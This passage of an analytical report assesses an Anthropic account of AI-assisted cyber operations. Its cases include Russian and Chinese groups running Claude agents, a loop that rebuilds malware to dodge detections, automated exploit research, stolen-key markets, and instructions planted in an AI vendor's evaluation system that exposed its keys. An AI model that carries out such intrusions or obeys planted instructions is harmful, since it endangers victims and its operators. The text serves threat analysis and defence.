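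Anthropic hedged this argument, writing that capable adversaries can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. It did not report how long a rebuild took, how many times the loop ran or how long each new version went undetected. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether GTG-20006 was outpacing defenders or had only built a system that might do so.

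The loop also works only against detections the attackers know about. They can test malware on security products they have obtained, but a defender may detect it in some other way and not disclose it. Anthropic's warning concerned defences that rely on static detections alone. Defenders can also watch for behaviour such as a program setting itself to start with Windows or interfering with a virus scanner. Making the file look different doesn't help if the program still has to do those things. Microsoft listed several detections of this kind for the hotel campaign, although one of the attackers' scripts was written to avoid a behavioural detection.

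The group also had a simpler defence against new signatures. Its malware could stop a victim's computer from receiving security updates, so a signature released the next day would never reach that computer. Microsoft found the same feature in malware from the hotel campaign. Blocking updates requires no AI during an attack, and on some computers it may have protected the group as effectively as constant rebuilding.

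Attackers were evading detection long before they had AI agents. Anthropic's account begins with the old cycle of building a tool, having it detected and building another. The AI loop makes that cycle faster and cheaper. A beginner who obtained the loop would still need working malware to put into it and a way to get the result onto a victim's computer.

### What Microsoft confirmed

Microsoft published its findings on 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's report. Microsoft calls the hotel attackers Storm-2945 and considers them part of Midnight Blizzard because of similarities in their techniques and victims. Its evidence differed from Anthropic's and included malware samples and activity in Microsoft accounts.

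Microsoft's findings support a large part of the Russian case. Microsoft described attackers hijacking Wi-Fi networks at hotels in several countries, installing malware through fake updates, using device code phishing, registering their own devices and collecting data from Microsoft 365 accounts. A name on Anthropic's malware list also closely matches the disguise of the main Windows malware that Microsoft analysed. Microsoft noticed that the affected networks had similar equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had reached services shared by many venues. The Wi-Fi vendors in Anthropic's account would explain that pattern.

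Microsoft's report confirms who the attackers probably were and how they got into accounts. It does not mention the drone companies, the North African identity records, the former Ukrainian officials or the automatic rebuilding of malware, so it does not confirm some of the largest thefts or the most striking use of AI.

Microsoft wrote that the attackers used AI to support "a significant portion" of their operations, without specifying which tasks. Its most concrete example is a password-stealing script with detailed comments explaining each coding decision, including how the script was meant to avoid particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft thought the consistent style and full comments might mean an AI model had helped write it. Microsoft also saw the attackers rapidly revising their main malware. The rebuilding loop would be expected to produce both kinds of evidence, but a careful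 programmer with enough time could have produced them too.

Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on the investigation, so its report is not fully independent. Microsoft could examine the malware and the hijacked networks itself, but its broad statement about AI is more likely to draw on what the AI companies told it. The two reports should therefore not count as two separate confirmations that AI did much of the work.

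*DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026), from the security company ReliaQuest, is a better independent check on the hotel attacks. It described the campaign about a week before Microsoft did. The researchers found compromised Wi-Fi equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia, and saw traffic to it from companies in finance, law, health care and other industries. They noted similarities to a different Russian group, APT28, but did not attribute the attacks to it. They wrote nothing about the attackers using AI, which doesn't contradict Anthropic, since redirected Wi-Fi traffic looks the same whether a person or an AI agent set it up. But outsiders have confirmed the attacks much more thoroughly than AI's part in them.

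### GTG-10007 and its parallel agents

Anthropic described GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. They targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies and companies in education, retail, energy, health care and finance. The group broke into systems, studied foreign governments' networks, looked for flaws in security products, developed malware and collected intelligence at the same time.

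Claude helped the group coordinate this work. As in other agent frameworks, a lead agent divided large tasks among many agents working in parallel. The group kept records between sessions, including target lists, stolen passwords, progress and standing instructions, so an agent could resume a campaign partway through. In a human team, people would have to assign the tasks and write handover notes, so AI saved organisational work as well as technical work.

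The clearest example of unattended work was a set of thirteen collection agents that ran on a schedule. They downloaded material from social media and selected websites, including public US military and government pages such as contract notices. Another system summarised the material, scored it and delivered it to a portal as digests in the style of intelligence reports. This could replace many hours of work by junior analysts.

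However, it required little hacking skill. Web crawlers have collected public pages automatically for decades, and a language model mainly adds the ability to read the pages and judge which ones seem important. Anthropic did not say whether the thirteen agents' daily digests contained anything useful or who read them.

People were more involved in the break-ins. Once they had access to a network, Claude mapped it, collected passwords and data, and used what it found to reach other machines. The group took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company, and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The group also reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them.

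Anthropic added that the operators worked hands-on only against victims in China. That is hard to reconcile with the Southeast Asian theft unless agents carried it out with little human involvement. If they did, the theft would be the group's most important example of autonomous hacking, but Anthropic did not explain how it happened.

### From possible flaws to working exploits

GTG-10007's most expert work was its search for zero-days. Anthropic argued that shortages of working exploits and of skilled people to use them had historically limited cyber operations. It called the group's system an "exploit foundry" because the system was meant to produce exploits continuously.

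Agents examined the software inside network devices and suggested where it might have a flaw. They then wrote code to test the idea, ran it against a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised the code until it worked. Successful exploits went into a private collection. Much of this research is reading unfamiliar code and following ideas that turn out to be wrong. Agents could continue this work overnight, and several could examine different parts of the same product at once.

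One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in one month. Any of these could turn out to be a misunderstanding of the code, a flaw that attackers cannot reach, or one the manufacturer already knows about. Anthropic did not report how many held up under further checks, so the number measures how quickly the group generated leads.

The group had firmer results from its research on a major security product designed to detect intrusions. It found multiple previously unknown flaws and validated them in its own lab. Anthropic did not say exactly how many. A successful lab test means that the flaw is real in the copy tested, but an exploit may still fail against a customer's system with different settings or additional defences. The same research also produced working exploits for several families of network and security devices.

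In a separate workflow, the group tried to exploit the same kinds of devices at government organisations around the world. Anthropic did not report that any of the new exploits succeeded against a real victim, but it did report that the group got into some networks through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels. The zero-day research may have been the group's most advanced work, but it may not have led to the confirmed thefts.

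The research still matters, because finding and validating several unknown flaws in a major security product is difficult, and a group that can keep doing it will eventually have exploits to use or sell. There is good evidence that AI sped up the research, since the agents were doing many of its slowest tasks around the clock. But Anthropic gave no figure for what the same people had found, or could have found, in a month without the agents, so the size of the speedup is unclear.

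### What the undergraduates could already do

Two of GTG-10007's operators were undergraduates, but they had relevant training. They were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive cyber operations role at another, QiAnXin.

CyberScoop credited the exploit foundry to the two students, but Anthropic identified them as two of several operators and did not say who built it. A more experienced colleague may have designed the system and asked the students to run it, or the students may have built all of it themselves.

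If they did, AI may well have lowered the skill they needed, as it may have done for the hacktivist. Experienced specialists normally do the research on unknown flaws in security products, and Claude might have saved two promising students several years of practice.

But the students would have started with a lot of knowledge that most people don't have. They knew how to obtain the software inside network devices, prepare it for analysis and set up a lab to test it. They told their agents to provide evidence for their findings, a sensible precaution because AI models can report flaws that don't exist. They also maintained a knowledge base about vulnerabilities for the agents to use. Claude may have suggested some of these measures, but someone had to recognise they were worth adopting.

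A complete beginner would struggle to tell whether a flaw an agent reported was new or even real. Nothing in Anthropic's account of GTG-10007 indicates that a beginner succeeded.

### More work from the same people

GTG-20006 provides the stronger evidence that AI saved labour, because Midnight Blizzard's history partly makes up for the missing comparison. The group was already phishing diplomats and officials and stealing their email. Agents took over registering web addresses, sending messages and sorting stolen data, which its staff would otherwise have had to do or leave undone. GTG-10007 has no comparable public history, but the work done by its thirteen collection agents and overnight research programme would also have taken people a great deal of time.

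Neither case shows how many people AI replaced. Anthropic referred to several operators in both groups but gave no headcount, and the control panel that Microsoft found in the hotel campaign supported separate accounts for multiple operators. The SVR could have kept the same number of staff and given each of them more targets. In SaferAI's formula, that would increase the number of attempts per attacker but not the number of attackers.

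AI may also have lowered the skill required of individual staff. An intelligence service might now assign a junior employee to supervise AI agents on a job that used to need a senior hacker. The public evidence does not rule this out, because Anthropic identified one GTG-20006 operator only as a Russian speaker who called themselves "JackPoterz" and did not describe their experience. Even so, a junior SVR employee would have colleagues to ask, established methods to follow and superiors who knew which targets mattered, while someone working alone with the same AI model would not.

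Other evidence also suggests that AI helps skilled attackers more than beginners. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, examined files attackers had left behind and found that what they could do with AI depended heavily on their existing skill. Novices created malicious tools, but with limited capabilities and success, while advanced users built far more sophisticated ones. If that pattern is common, AI could make beginners more dangerous and still widen the gap between them and a group like Midnight Blizzard.

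## How did AI change what an attack costs?

Handing work to AI agents saves an attacker money only if the agents cost less than the people they replace. The attacker has to get access to a model, find software that turns it into an agent, and still do whatever the agent can't. Anthropic's chapter describes small groups doing a great deal of work, but it gives no cost figures for any operation, whether for AI fees, servers or working hours, so it doesn't show how much money they saved. Researchers who study the criminal market have published some of the missing prices.

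### What a stolen key is worth to an attacker

According to Anthropic, attackers who obtain someone else's AI credentials can sell them, run attacks using computing power the owner pays for, and disguise their activity as the owner's.

The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several break-ins and moved their own work onto them. They used one key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached, while frkoo continued developing the card shop. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys.

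The owners of such keys can face large bills. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reported that Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business, had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access. But these bills are a poor guide to what a cyberattack costs, because thieves resell much of the access they steal and the buyers may use it for anything.

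The AI fees for an attack may be less than a dollar. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes an academic prototype that uses AI to run a ransomware attack from start to finish. Each run used 23,000 tokens, the chunks of text by which AI companies bill, and cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's price for GPT-5. A criminal who steals an API key to avoid the fee therefore saves very little on a short attack. Agents that work on several victims for days would use far more tokens.

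The cover that stolen keys provide is probably worth more. An attacker who uses their own account leaves a trail and loses access when the AI company bans them. With a supply of stolen keys, they can switch to another key after a ban. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, a report from the security company Okta, warned that stolen access makes it much harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source. The AI company can still see the requests, though, and Anthropic did find the people described in its chapter.

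### Brokers, resellers and GTG-50021

Attackers can buy stolen AI access instead of stealing keys themselves. The security company Sysdig dates the theft of AI access, often called LLMjacking, to May 2024 and describes an underground market that has grown around it since. Muncaster reported that Mandiant has begun to see some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in reselling. The resellers run gateways that pool access from many sources and use it to handle customers' requests. Anthropic described similar networks, which add newly stolen keys as the old ones run out.

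Kirk found sellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, ranked resellers by median discount, which reached 97.8%.

Some of this access comes from fraud or unauthorised resale rather than stolen keys. One service that Kirk examined, Poison Claude, collected the $100 credits that Amazon's cloud business gives to new customers, and had nearly 900 active users. Other brokers buy credits that startups have not used. A startup founder forwarded one offer of access at 40% to 50% below list price to Lenhard (2026), who reproduced it in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*

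Many of the buyers are developers looking for cheap access rather than attackers, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Customers in China cannot buy Claude directly. The Information reported in *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* that, according to an occupant, six of about thirty tenants in a Beijing office building sold access to Claude. Attackers therefore benefit from a market that would exist without them.

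GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, cheated customers in this market. It offered them discounted access to Claude but secretly sent their requests to a different AI model. Its software also installed a program that stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

Buyers who use unofficial resellers may not get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three such resellers that academic researchers had used. They checked the identity of 24 of the models on offer by comparing their answers to carefully chosen questions with those of the official versions, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

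These shops were not criminal, but criminals who buy access face the same problem and cannot realistically complain to the AI company. An agent running on a weaker model than its operator expects will make more mistakes, so the buyer saves less than the advertised discount suggests.

### Agent frameworks that anyone can download

An attacker with access to a model also needs software that runs it as a group of agents. Anthropic reported that both the hacktivist and GTG-50020, a criminal actor, used public frameworks such as PentAGI. The main piece of software was therefore free for both of them.

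Criminals have also begun to sell packages that require less setup. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) described MONST3R-AI, a tool that the security company Bitsight found on a restricted criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen keys, sets a spending limit and gives the agent a list of targets. The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify the claim.

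A stolen key stops working once its owner or the AI company revokes it. Attackers can avoid this by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a rented server with no company monitoring the requests. Bitsight saw mentions of such models rise sharply on criminal forums between February and August 2026. Attackers who run these models have to pay for a server or break into someone else's. Google suspects that a China-linked espionage group has been running AI models inside cloud systems it had already broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*).

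*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model of attackers and defenders who both invest in AI. It separates the fixed cost of adopting AI from the cost of using more of it. A large criminal group can spread the fixed cost over hundreds of attacks, but someone planning only a few cannot. Free frameworks and ready-made tools mostly reduce the fixed cost, so they should matter most to small operators.

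### GTG-50020 and the thirty AI companies

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal actor that used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one break-in, it took about 26 GB of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either by extorting the victim or selling the data. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid.

The actor then turned to the AI industry, slipping malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated system for running evaluations. The system exposed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The actor's operation switched automatically to those keys and continued attacking the vendor and other targets at the vendor's expense.

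A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The actor had found one method that worked and adapted it slightly for each company. Anthropic did not report how many of these attacks succeeded, so these figures measure only how quickly the actor could attempt attacks.

Attackers have long reused one method on many targets, but adapting it to each target was expensive because someone had to examine every company's systems and work out what was different. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that this expense had long forced criminals to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable victim and launching the same generic attack on millions of people. AI agents that adapt attacks cheaply allow something in between, as in the case of the thirty companies targeted in four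 days.

However, the actor did not reach its main goal, which it said was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes and every one failed. AI lets an attacker make more attempts, which helps if each has a reasonable chance of working. An attacker who exploits a common weakness will eventually find companies that have it, but repetition does little against a target that doesn't.

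### When does an attack pay?

Anthropic's argument about marginal targets depends on costs falling while payoffs stay much the same. It expected attackers to respond by running more operations and putting less effort into each. A criminal who wants to make money should attack when:

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of attempts succeed and each attempt costs $5,000, mostly in skilled labour. The attacker needs a payoff of more than $100,000 to profit on average. If AI cuts the cost to $200, any payoff above $4,000 is enough. A firm that would pay a $20,000 ransom was unprofitable to attack at the old cost, because an attempt would bring in only $1,000 on average. At $200 per attempt, attacking the same firm would be profitable even with its defences unchanged.

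By the same calculation, the firm has to block a larger share of attacks as they get cheaper. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack succeeds unless the defender blocks it, and attacking stops being worthwhile once the share of blocked attacks exceeds 1 − cost ÷ payoff. With a payoff of $20,000, the firm has to block more than 75% of attacks if each attempt costs $5,000, and more than 99% if each costs $200.

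Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used a similar model to explain why criminals had mostly ignored software with few users. In it, the value of an attack is the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing an exploit. Software with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrated on popular software. If AI can cheaply find simple flaws in less popular programs, those programs become worth attacking too.

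The model assumes a capable criminal group with limited money and time. It therefore supports the claim that AI lowers the resources needed for an attack, even if attackers need as much skill as before. For example, the experts who already run ransomware could start robbing smaller firms.

### Do payoffs really stay the same?

AI may increase what an attacker earns from each victim. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An AI model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it marked as passwords were correct. A conventional search tool found about half as many and was right less than 70% of the time. Searching all the emails cost $60 to $100 with the models they recommended for their price, compared with $1.50 with the conventional tool, so an attacker would choose AI only because it found more to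 sell.

The market for AI access has also made some victims more valuable to attackers. A small software company might hold little data worth selling, but its AI key may have no spending limit. If a thief can run up $100,000 of use before the company notices, and resells it at 70% to 90% off, the key brings in $10,000 to $30,000 before the resellers take their share. That would make the company worth attacking even if the attack cost as much as before. Some of GTG-50020's thirty targets may have been companies like this.

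But payoffs could fall if many attackers reach the same conclusion. Stolen data is worth less when more of it is for sale, and a company that criminals extort repeatedly may run out of money or decide not to pay. Anthropic wrote that payoffs remain "largely unchanged", but gave no figures for what attackers earned.

Most of the targets in Anthropic's cases would have attracted attackers before AI. The ShinyHunters affiliates' victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records and a technology provider from which they took more than a terabyte of data. GTG-50020 demanded $1.5 million, which would have justified a $5,000 attack even with a 1% chance of payment. The nonprofit is a more plausible example of a victim that attackers might once have skipped, but Anthropic did not describe what they hoped to gain from it. This calculation fits spies and hacktivists less well because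 they are not looking for a profit.

Cheaper attacks could lead criminals to target bigger victims. Barrett and colleagues, in SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated that AI would increase the number of attacks in most of their scenarios but reduce it in one espionage scenario. They also considered whether AI would let attackers who now target small firms attack larger and better-defended ones. A gang that saves $4,800 on each attack can spend that money on 24 more attempts at $200 each, or on one much more careful attempt against a bank.

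### Costs that remain

People still choose targets, review results and turn stolen data into money. Some of this work, such as negotiating with a victim and laundering the payment, is needed only after a successful break-in, so its cost is added directly to the minimum payoff. If it takes $3,000 of someone's time, the minimum payoff in the illustrative example rises by 3% at the old cost of an attempt, from $100,000 to $103,000, but by 75% at the new cost, from $4,000 to $7,000. The remaining human work therefore protects small victims much more than large ones.

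By contrast, someone may have to check what the agents found after every attempt. If each check takes an hour and costs $50, an attempt costs $250 instead of $200, and thirty targets need thirty hours of checking. Agents can do some of this checking too. GTG-50020 used a system that retested each finding before adding it to a report. Claude also suggested ransom amounts in the extortion case that Anthropic reported in August 2025, so collecting money may also cost less.

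Attackers who rely on stolen keys have to keep replacing them. Owners can set spending limits and restrict a key to their own network, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. But replacements are easy to find. Kirk examined data, released on Telegram, that malware had collected from 5,871 computers. It contained thousands of still-valid login sessions for technology and AI services, and dozens of working API keys. The malware Anthropic described can also steal a victim's new session after the victim resets the old one. Revoking keys therefore interrupts attackers and adds to their work, but on this evidence it does not make AI access scarce.

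Defenders can use AI to reduce their own costs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that models can help find flaws sooner and automate fixing them. Companies can also download PentAGI as easily as criminals can. If better defences cut the chance of success from 5% to 1%, an attack that costs $200 needs a payoff of more than $20,000 instead of $4,000, which would make the small firm in the example unprofitable to attack again.

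Defence spending may, however, give attackers more reason to invest in AI. In *The Adversarial Discount*, attackers use AI partly to weaken defenders' protection. The more protection there is, the more they gain from this investment, so defenders lose some of the benefit of their spending. Defenders also have to act before they can benefit from cheaper tools. A large bank has staff who can run an AI agent against its network and fix what it finds, but a small firm that was never worth attacking may have had no reason to hire anyone who could.

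## Does sophistication still show who is behind an attack?

Advanced attacks used to be expensive, so investigators took them as a sign that a state was paying. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky exposed Equation, a hacking group that is probably part of the US National Security Agency. Equation had obtained design information on hard drives from the world's 12 leading manufacturers and used it to write malware that hid in the software that runs the drive, where it survived even if the victim wiped the drive. Secrecy is also expensive. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Buchanan, Belfer Center, 2017) pointed out that some groups use different tools for each operation, so that a defender who discovers one operation does not find the rest. An individual or small group probably could not afford to do this.

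Canfil (2016) wrote in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that people generally assume, not always correctly, that a more sophisticated attack is more likely to come from a state. One example was the hack of the US Democratic National Committee, which became public in 2016. The intruders had been inside its servers for more than a year, and the attack's sophistication suggested a foreign intelligence service rather than ordinary hacktivists.

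Anthropic argued that sophistication no longer shows who is behind an attack, because it had seen both criminals and states build custom tools and run AI agents against many victims. It argued that intent now distinguishes the two. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google's threat intelligence group had just given a similar warning about attackers with few resources.

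### How a signal loses its value

Sophistication helps an investigator identify a state attacker only if it is much more common in state operations than in other attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states carry out 20 of every 100 attacks, and criminals, hacktivists and others carry out the remaining 80. If 80% of the state operations look sophisticated but only 5% of the others do, states account for 16 sophisticated-looking attacks and everyone else for 4. An investigator who sees one of these 20 attacks can be 80% confident that a state is behind it.

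Now suppose that AI raises the second figure from 5% to 60%. There are still 16 sophisticated-looking attacks by states, but there are 48 by others. The probability that a state is responsible falls to 16 in 64, or 25%, which is barely higher than the 20% the investigator started with. The general rule is:

odds after seeing sophistication = starting odds × (share of state attacks that look sophisticated ÷ share of other attacks that do)

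In the example, AI reduces the ratio in brackets from 16 to about 1.3. The share for states stays at 80%, which is a reasonable simplification because CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* described AI as only refining capabilities that state espionage groups already had.

Anthropic's chapter does not estimate what share of criminals and hacktivists now look sophisticated, so readers cannot tell from it whether 60% is realistic. If the share rose only to 20%, the probability that a government was behind a sophisticated-looking attack would still fall to 50%, even though most attackers outside government would look crude. AI could also increase the number of attacks from outside government. If it doubled that number and raised the share to 60%, the probability would be about 14%.

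A crude attack would still suggest that a state was not responsible. In the original example, the chance that a state was behind it rises only from 5% to 11% when AI makes 60% of non-state attacks look sophisticated.

Anthropic did not report that any investigator had mistaken one of the criminals or hacktivists it described for a state. Such a mistake is most plausible with the French-speaking hacktivist, because that campaign of political break-ins and leaks resembles the 2016 hacking and leaking that targeted the Democrats. Someone who reasoned as people did then might have suspected a foreign intelligence service.

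### Was sophistication ever a good guide?

Long before AI agents could run attacks, Guitton and Korzak warned in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (2013) that an attack's sophistication might not be enough to determine its origin. Buchanan's paper gives reasons to distrust both percentages in the example.

Many attacks that victims call sophisticated are not. The British telecoms company TalkTalk suffered several breaches in 2015 and described one as "sophisticated and coordinated". Attackers got in at least once through SQL injection, which basic precautions block, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Buchanan explained that a company looks less negligent, and has a stronger insurance claim, if its attackers seem unstoppable. Security firms also get more attention for reports about impressive adversaries. By 2019, victims blaming "sophisticated" hackers included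 a hamburger chain and a high school with 1,200 students, according to Axios' *The myth of the sophisticated hacker*. An experienced investigator would not rely on a victim's press release, but these claims shape what the public believes about an attack.

States also have good reasons to look unsophisticated. Public tools cost less than custom ones, need less training and make their users harder to identify. Buchanan argued that capable attackers therefore use the simplest tool that will work and save their best ones for difficult targets. Researchers believe Equation, for example, used its hard-drive malware only five times.

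The 80% in the example may therefore be too high. If only 40% of state operations look sophisticated, the chance that a sophisticated attack came from a state is 67% before AI and 14% after it. The chance for a crude attack after AI would be 27%. With these numbers, AI would give investigators more reason to suspect a state when an attack looked crude than when it looked sophisticated.

This calculation treats sophistication as a single quality, but Buchanan divided it into several, including how fast attackers work, how many mistakes they make, how well they hide and how hard they are to remove. AI does not affect these equally. Buchanan considered speed a likely sign of an experienced team, but criminals with AI agents now complete breaches in two or three hours, so speed has probably lost much of its value as evidence. The number of victims has probably lost much of its value too.

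An attacker's mistakes and ability to hide may still help show who is behind an attack. The criminal frkoo used advanced automation but exposed passwords and server addresses. Anthropic described nothing comparable to Equation's hard-drive malware in its criminal and hacktivist cases. Lawfare found undeniable evidence that AI makes less capable attackers more efficient, but little evidence that it makes operations better at getting in, achieving their aims and avoiding detection. Anthropic's statement that criminals and states now have the same advanced capabilities is therefore too broad. Investigators should no longer conclude from speed and volume alone that a state is behind an attack, but malware like Equation's would still be strong evidence of one.

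### How Anthropic identified its attackers

Anthropic learned a good deal about the attackers it described without relying on how sophisticated their attacks were. It connected GTG-20006 to Russia through an operator's language, the group's targets and methods, and public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. For GTG-10007, it used the operators' language and probable location, along with two students' degree course and job history. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had different tools, but Anthropic linked them through their similar approaches and goals. It also listed several attackers' online handles.

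One of these clues, an attacker's methods, is easy to confuse with sophistication. Device code phishing helps investigators identify Midnight Blizzard because they have seen the group use it before, and a simple technique the group was known to use would help just as much.

With such evidence, attribution can still be possible even though sophistication is a weaker signal. In the example, states carry out 16 sophisticated-looking attacks after AI, and others carry out 48. Suppose 8 of the 16 target defence ministries, but only 2 of the 48 do. An investigator who sees a sophisticated-looking attack on a defence ministry can again be 80% confident that a state is responsible.

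Attribution specialists have long recommended combining evidence in this way. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) questioned the common view that attribution depends mainly on forensic evidence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises their approach as an art that also draws on strategic assessment, behaviour and intuition. Canfil proposed first narrowing the list of suspects by asking which states had the motive and the means to use hackers outside government, and only then examining technical details. In the example, this would give the investigator better starting odds, which matter more when sophistication is weak evidence of who is responsible. Some companies also have formal procedures, such as TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, which describes scoring the evidence, testing for bias and grouping related attacks before deciding whom to name.

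This evidence may not fully identify an attacker. Anthropic may know where the operators of GTG-10007 lived and studied without knowing whom they worked for. It called GTG-10007 an espionage operation and found that it collected material of interest to a state, but did not name a sponsor. The operators also concentrated their hands-on work on victims in China, which is an odd choice for a Chinese foreign intelligence operation.

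### Does intent separate criminals from states?

Investigators infer an attacker's intent from whom the attacker targets, what the attacker takes and what happens to the data afterwards. This works well for GTG-20006, since few criminals would spend days studying a drone's vision system and also read the messages of former Ukrainian officials. The inference is less reliable when states and criminals want the same things.

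Some state groups steal money. North Korea's Lazarus Group is known for stealing cryptocurrency, and the Chinese state-sponsored group APT41 carries out both espionage and attacks for profit, as Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) noted in *Synthetic APTs*. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told SecurityWeek that a ransomware attack might at first seem financially motivated and only later turn out to have a geopolitical purpose.

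Attackers can also lie about their motives. After the Democratic National Committee hack, someone calling themselves Guccifer 2.0 claimed responsibility and published stolen documents. They claimed to be a Romanian with no strong political leanings, but the security company CrowdStrike and others linked the hack to Russian groups. If a state and a hacktivist both want to embarrass a political party, they may behave almost identically.

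Contractors make it even harder to tell criminals from states. *Not Out of Control* (Herpig, 2026) says China's government contracts out part of its cyber operations and accepts loose behaviour in exchange for being able to run many operations. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the US Justice Department seized web domains in August 2026 that were used by a contractor group that had worked for a Chinese company. The company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. The people in such a group may simply want to be paid while their client wants intelligence, so there may be no single answer to whether the attacker is a criminal or a state.

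Intent is still valuable evidence, but it was never a clean dividing line, and AI has not made it one.

### Can AI agents imitate a particular state?

Investigators often identify a group by its usual techniques, and AI could weaken this evidence too. Balassone and colleagues tested this by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to act as five known state groups from Russia, China and North Korea. They gave it each group's public profile from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and ran 20 simulated attacks on two networks with AI defenders. In the ten attacks on a company network, 55% to 80% of Claude's techniques, depending on the group, appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. The researchers, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, concluded that individuals can now act like known state groups and that this fundamentally undermines attribution based on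 techniques.

The results are better evidence that attacks run by the same AI look alike than that AI can convincingly frame a particular state. Many groups use the same common techniques, so a match of 55% to 80% means little unless we know how well each attack also matched the other groups' profiles. Claude used only 4% to 34% of the relevant techniques in each profile, and the researchers wrote that the attacks bore little resemblance to the assigned groups. All five versions of Claude began in the same way, whichever group they were assigned. They also failed to get in through phishing, deploy custom malware or cover their tracks.

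That similarity would still cause problems for investigators. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, explained in its *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* that two unrelated attackers might leave very similar traces because they use the same agent, and that one attacker might look different at each victim because the agent chose different methods. Kasabji expected investigators to rely more on targets, timing and the information attackers repeatedly seek, since people still decide what they want.

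AI agents leave some new evidence. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer an attacking agent valuable-looking passwords but first require it to write some text, such as a record of a system change. Models write these records differently, so the researchers compared the text with samples from known models. Using this comparison, and the model's name when the agent gave it, they identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified the right surrounding software out of four candidates in 92% of tests, using clues such as how long it waits before abandoning a command. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify the model.

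This shows what carried out an attack, but not who ordered it. Thousands of people may use the same model and free framework, so a match would narrow the list of suspects very little. An unusual framework built by the attacker would reveal more, because finding it at several victims would suggest the attacks were connected. In a separate study, Anthropic expected the software attackers build around a model to become the best sign of how dangerous those attackers are, because less skilled attackers can now also work across the whole kill chain.

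AI companies can see more than victims can, including the language an attacker writes in and whether several accounts appear to be working together. Anthropic's success at attribution may therefore be a poor guide to how well a hacked company could do with only its server records. AI companies lose this advantage when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Lee also warned that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal misuse of their products.

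An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 shows how little investigators may learn from the remaining evidence. According to Lee, up to eight AI agents, running on software built from two open-source frameworks, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. The Israeli security company Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was behind it.

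## What can a set of selected cases not show?

Most of the evidence for Anthropic's thesis comes from a few operations that Anthropic chose to publish, which limits what can be learned from it. Anthropic wrote that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and described them as the most notable and novel activity it had identified so far.

A well-documented case can show that something is possible. If one hacktivist with AI agents got inside at least 14 organisations, such a campaign is possible, however unusual. Published cases also set a minimum for the true amount of harm, which cannot be lower than the harm already on record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses databases of AI incidents in this way.

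Selected cases cannot show how often AI helps attackers or whether the average attacker gained anything. Suppose 1,000 attackers use Claude in a year and Anthropic publishes the five most impressive operations. Anthropic could publish the same five cases whether AI helped 500 of the attackers do far more than before or helped only those five.

Relying on selected cases weakens some of Anthropic's claims more than others. One convincing case could show that AI can make up for missing skill. But the claim that criminals now attack previously marginal targets is about what many attackers do, so supporting it requires counts of such attacks.

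### How a case gets published

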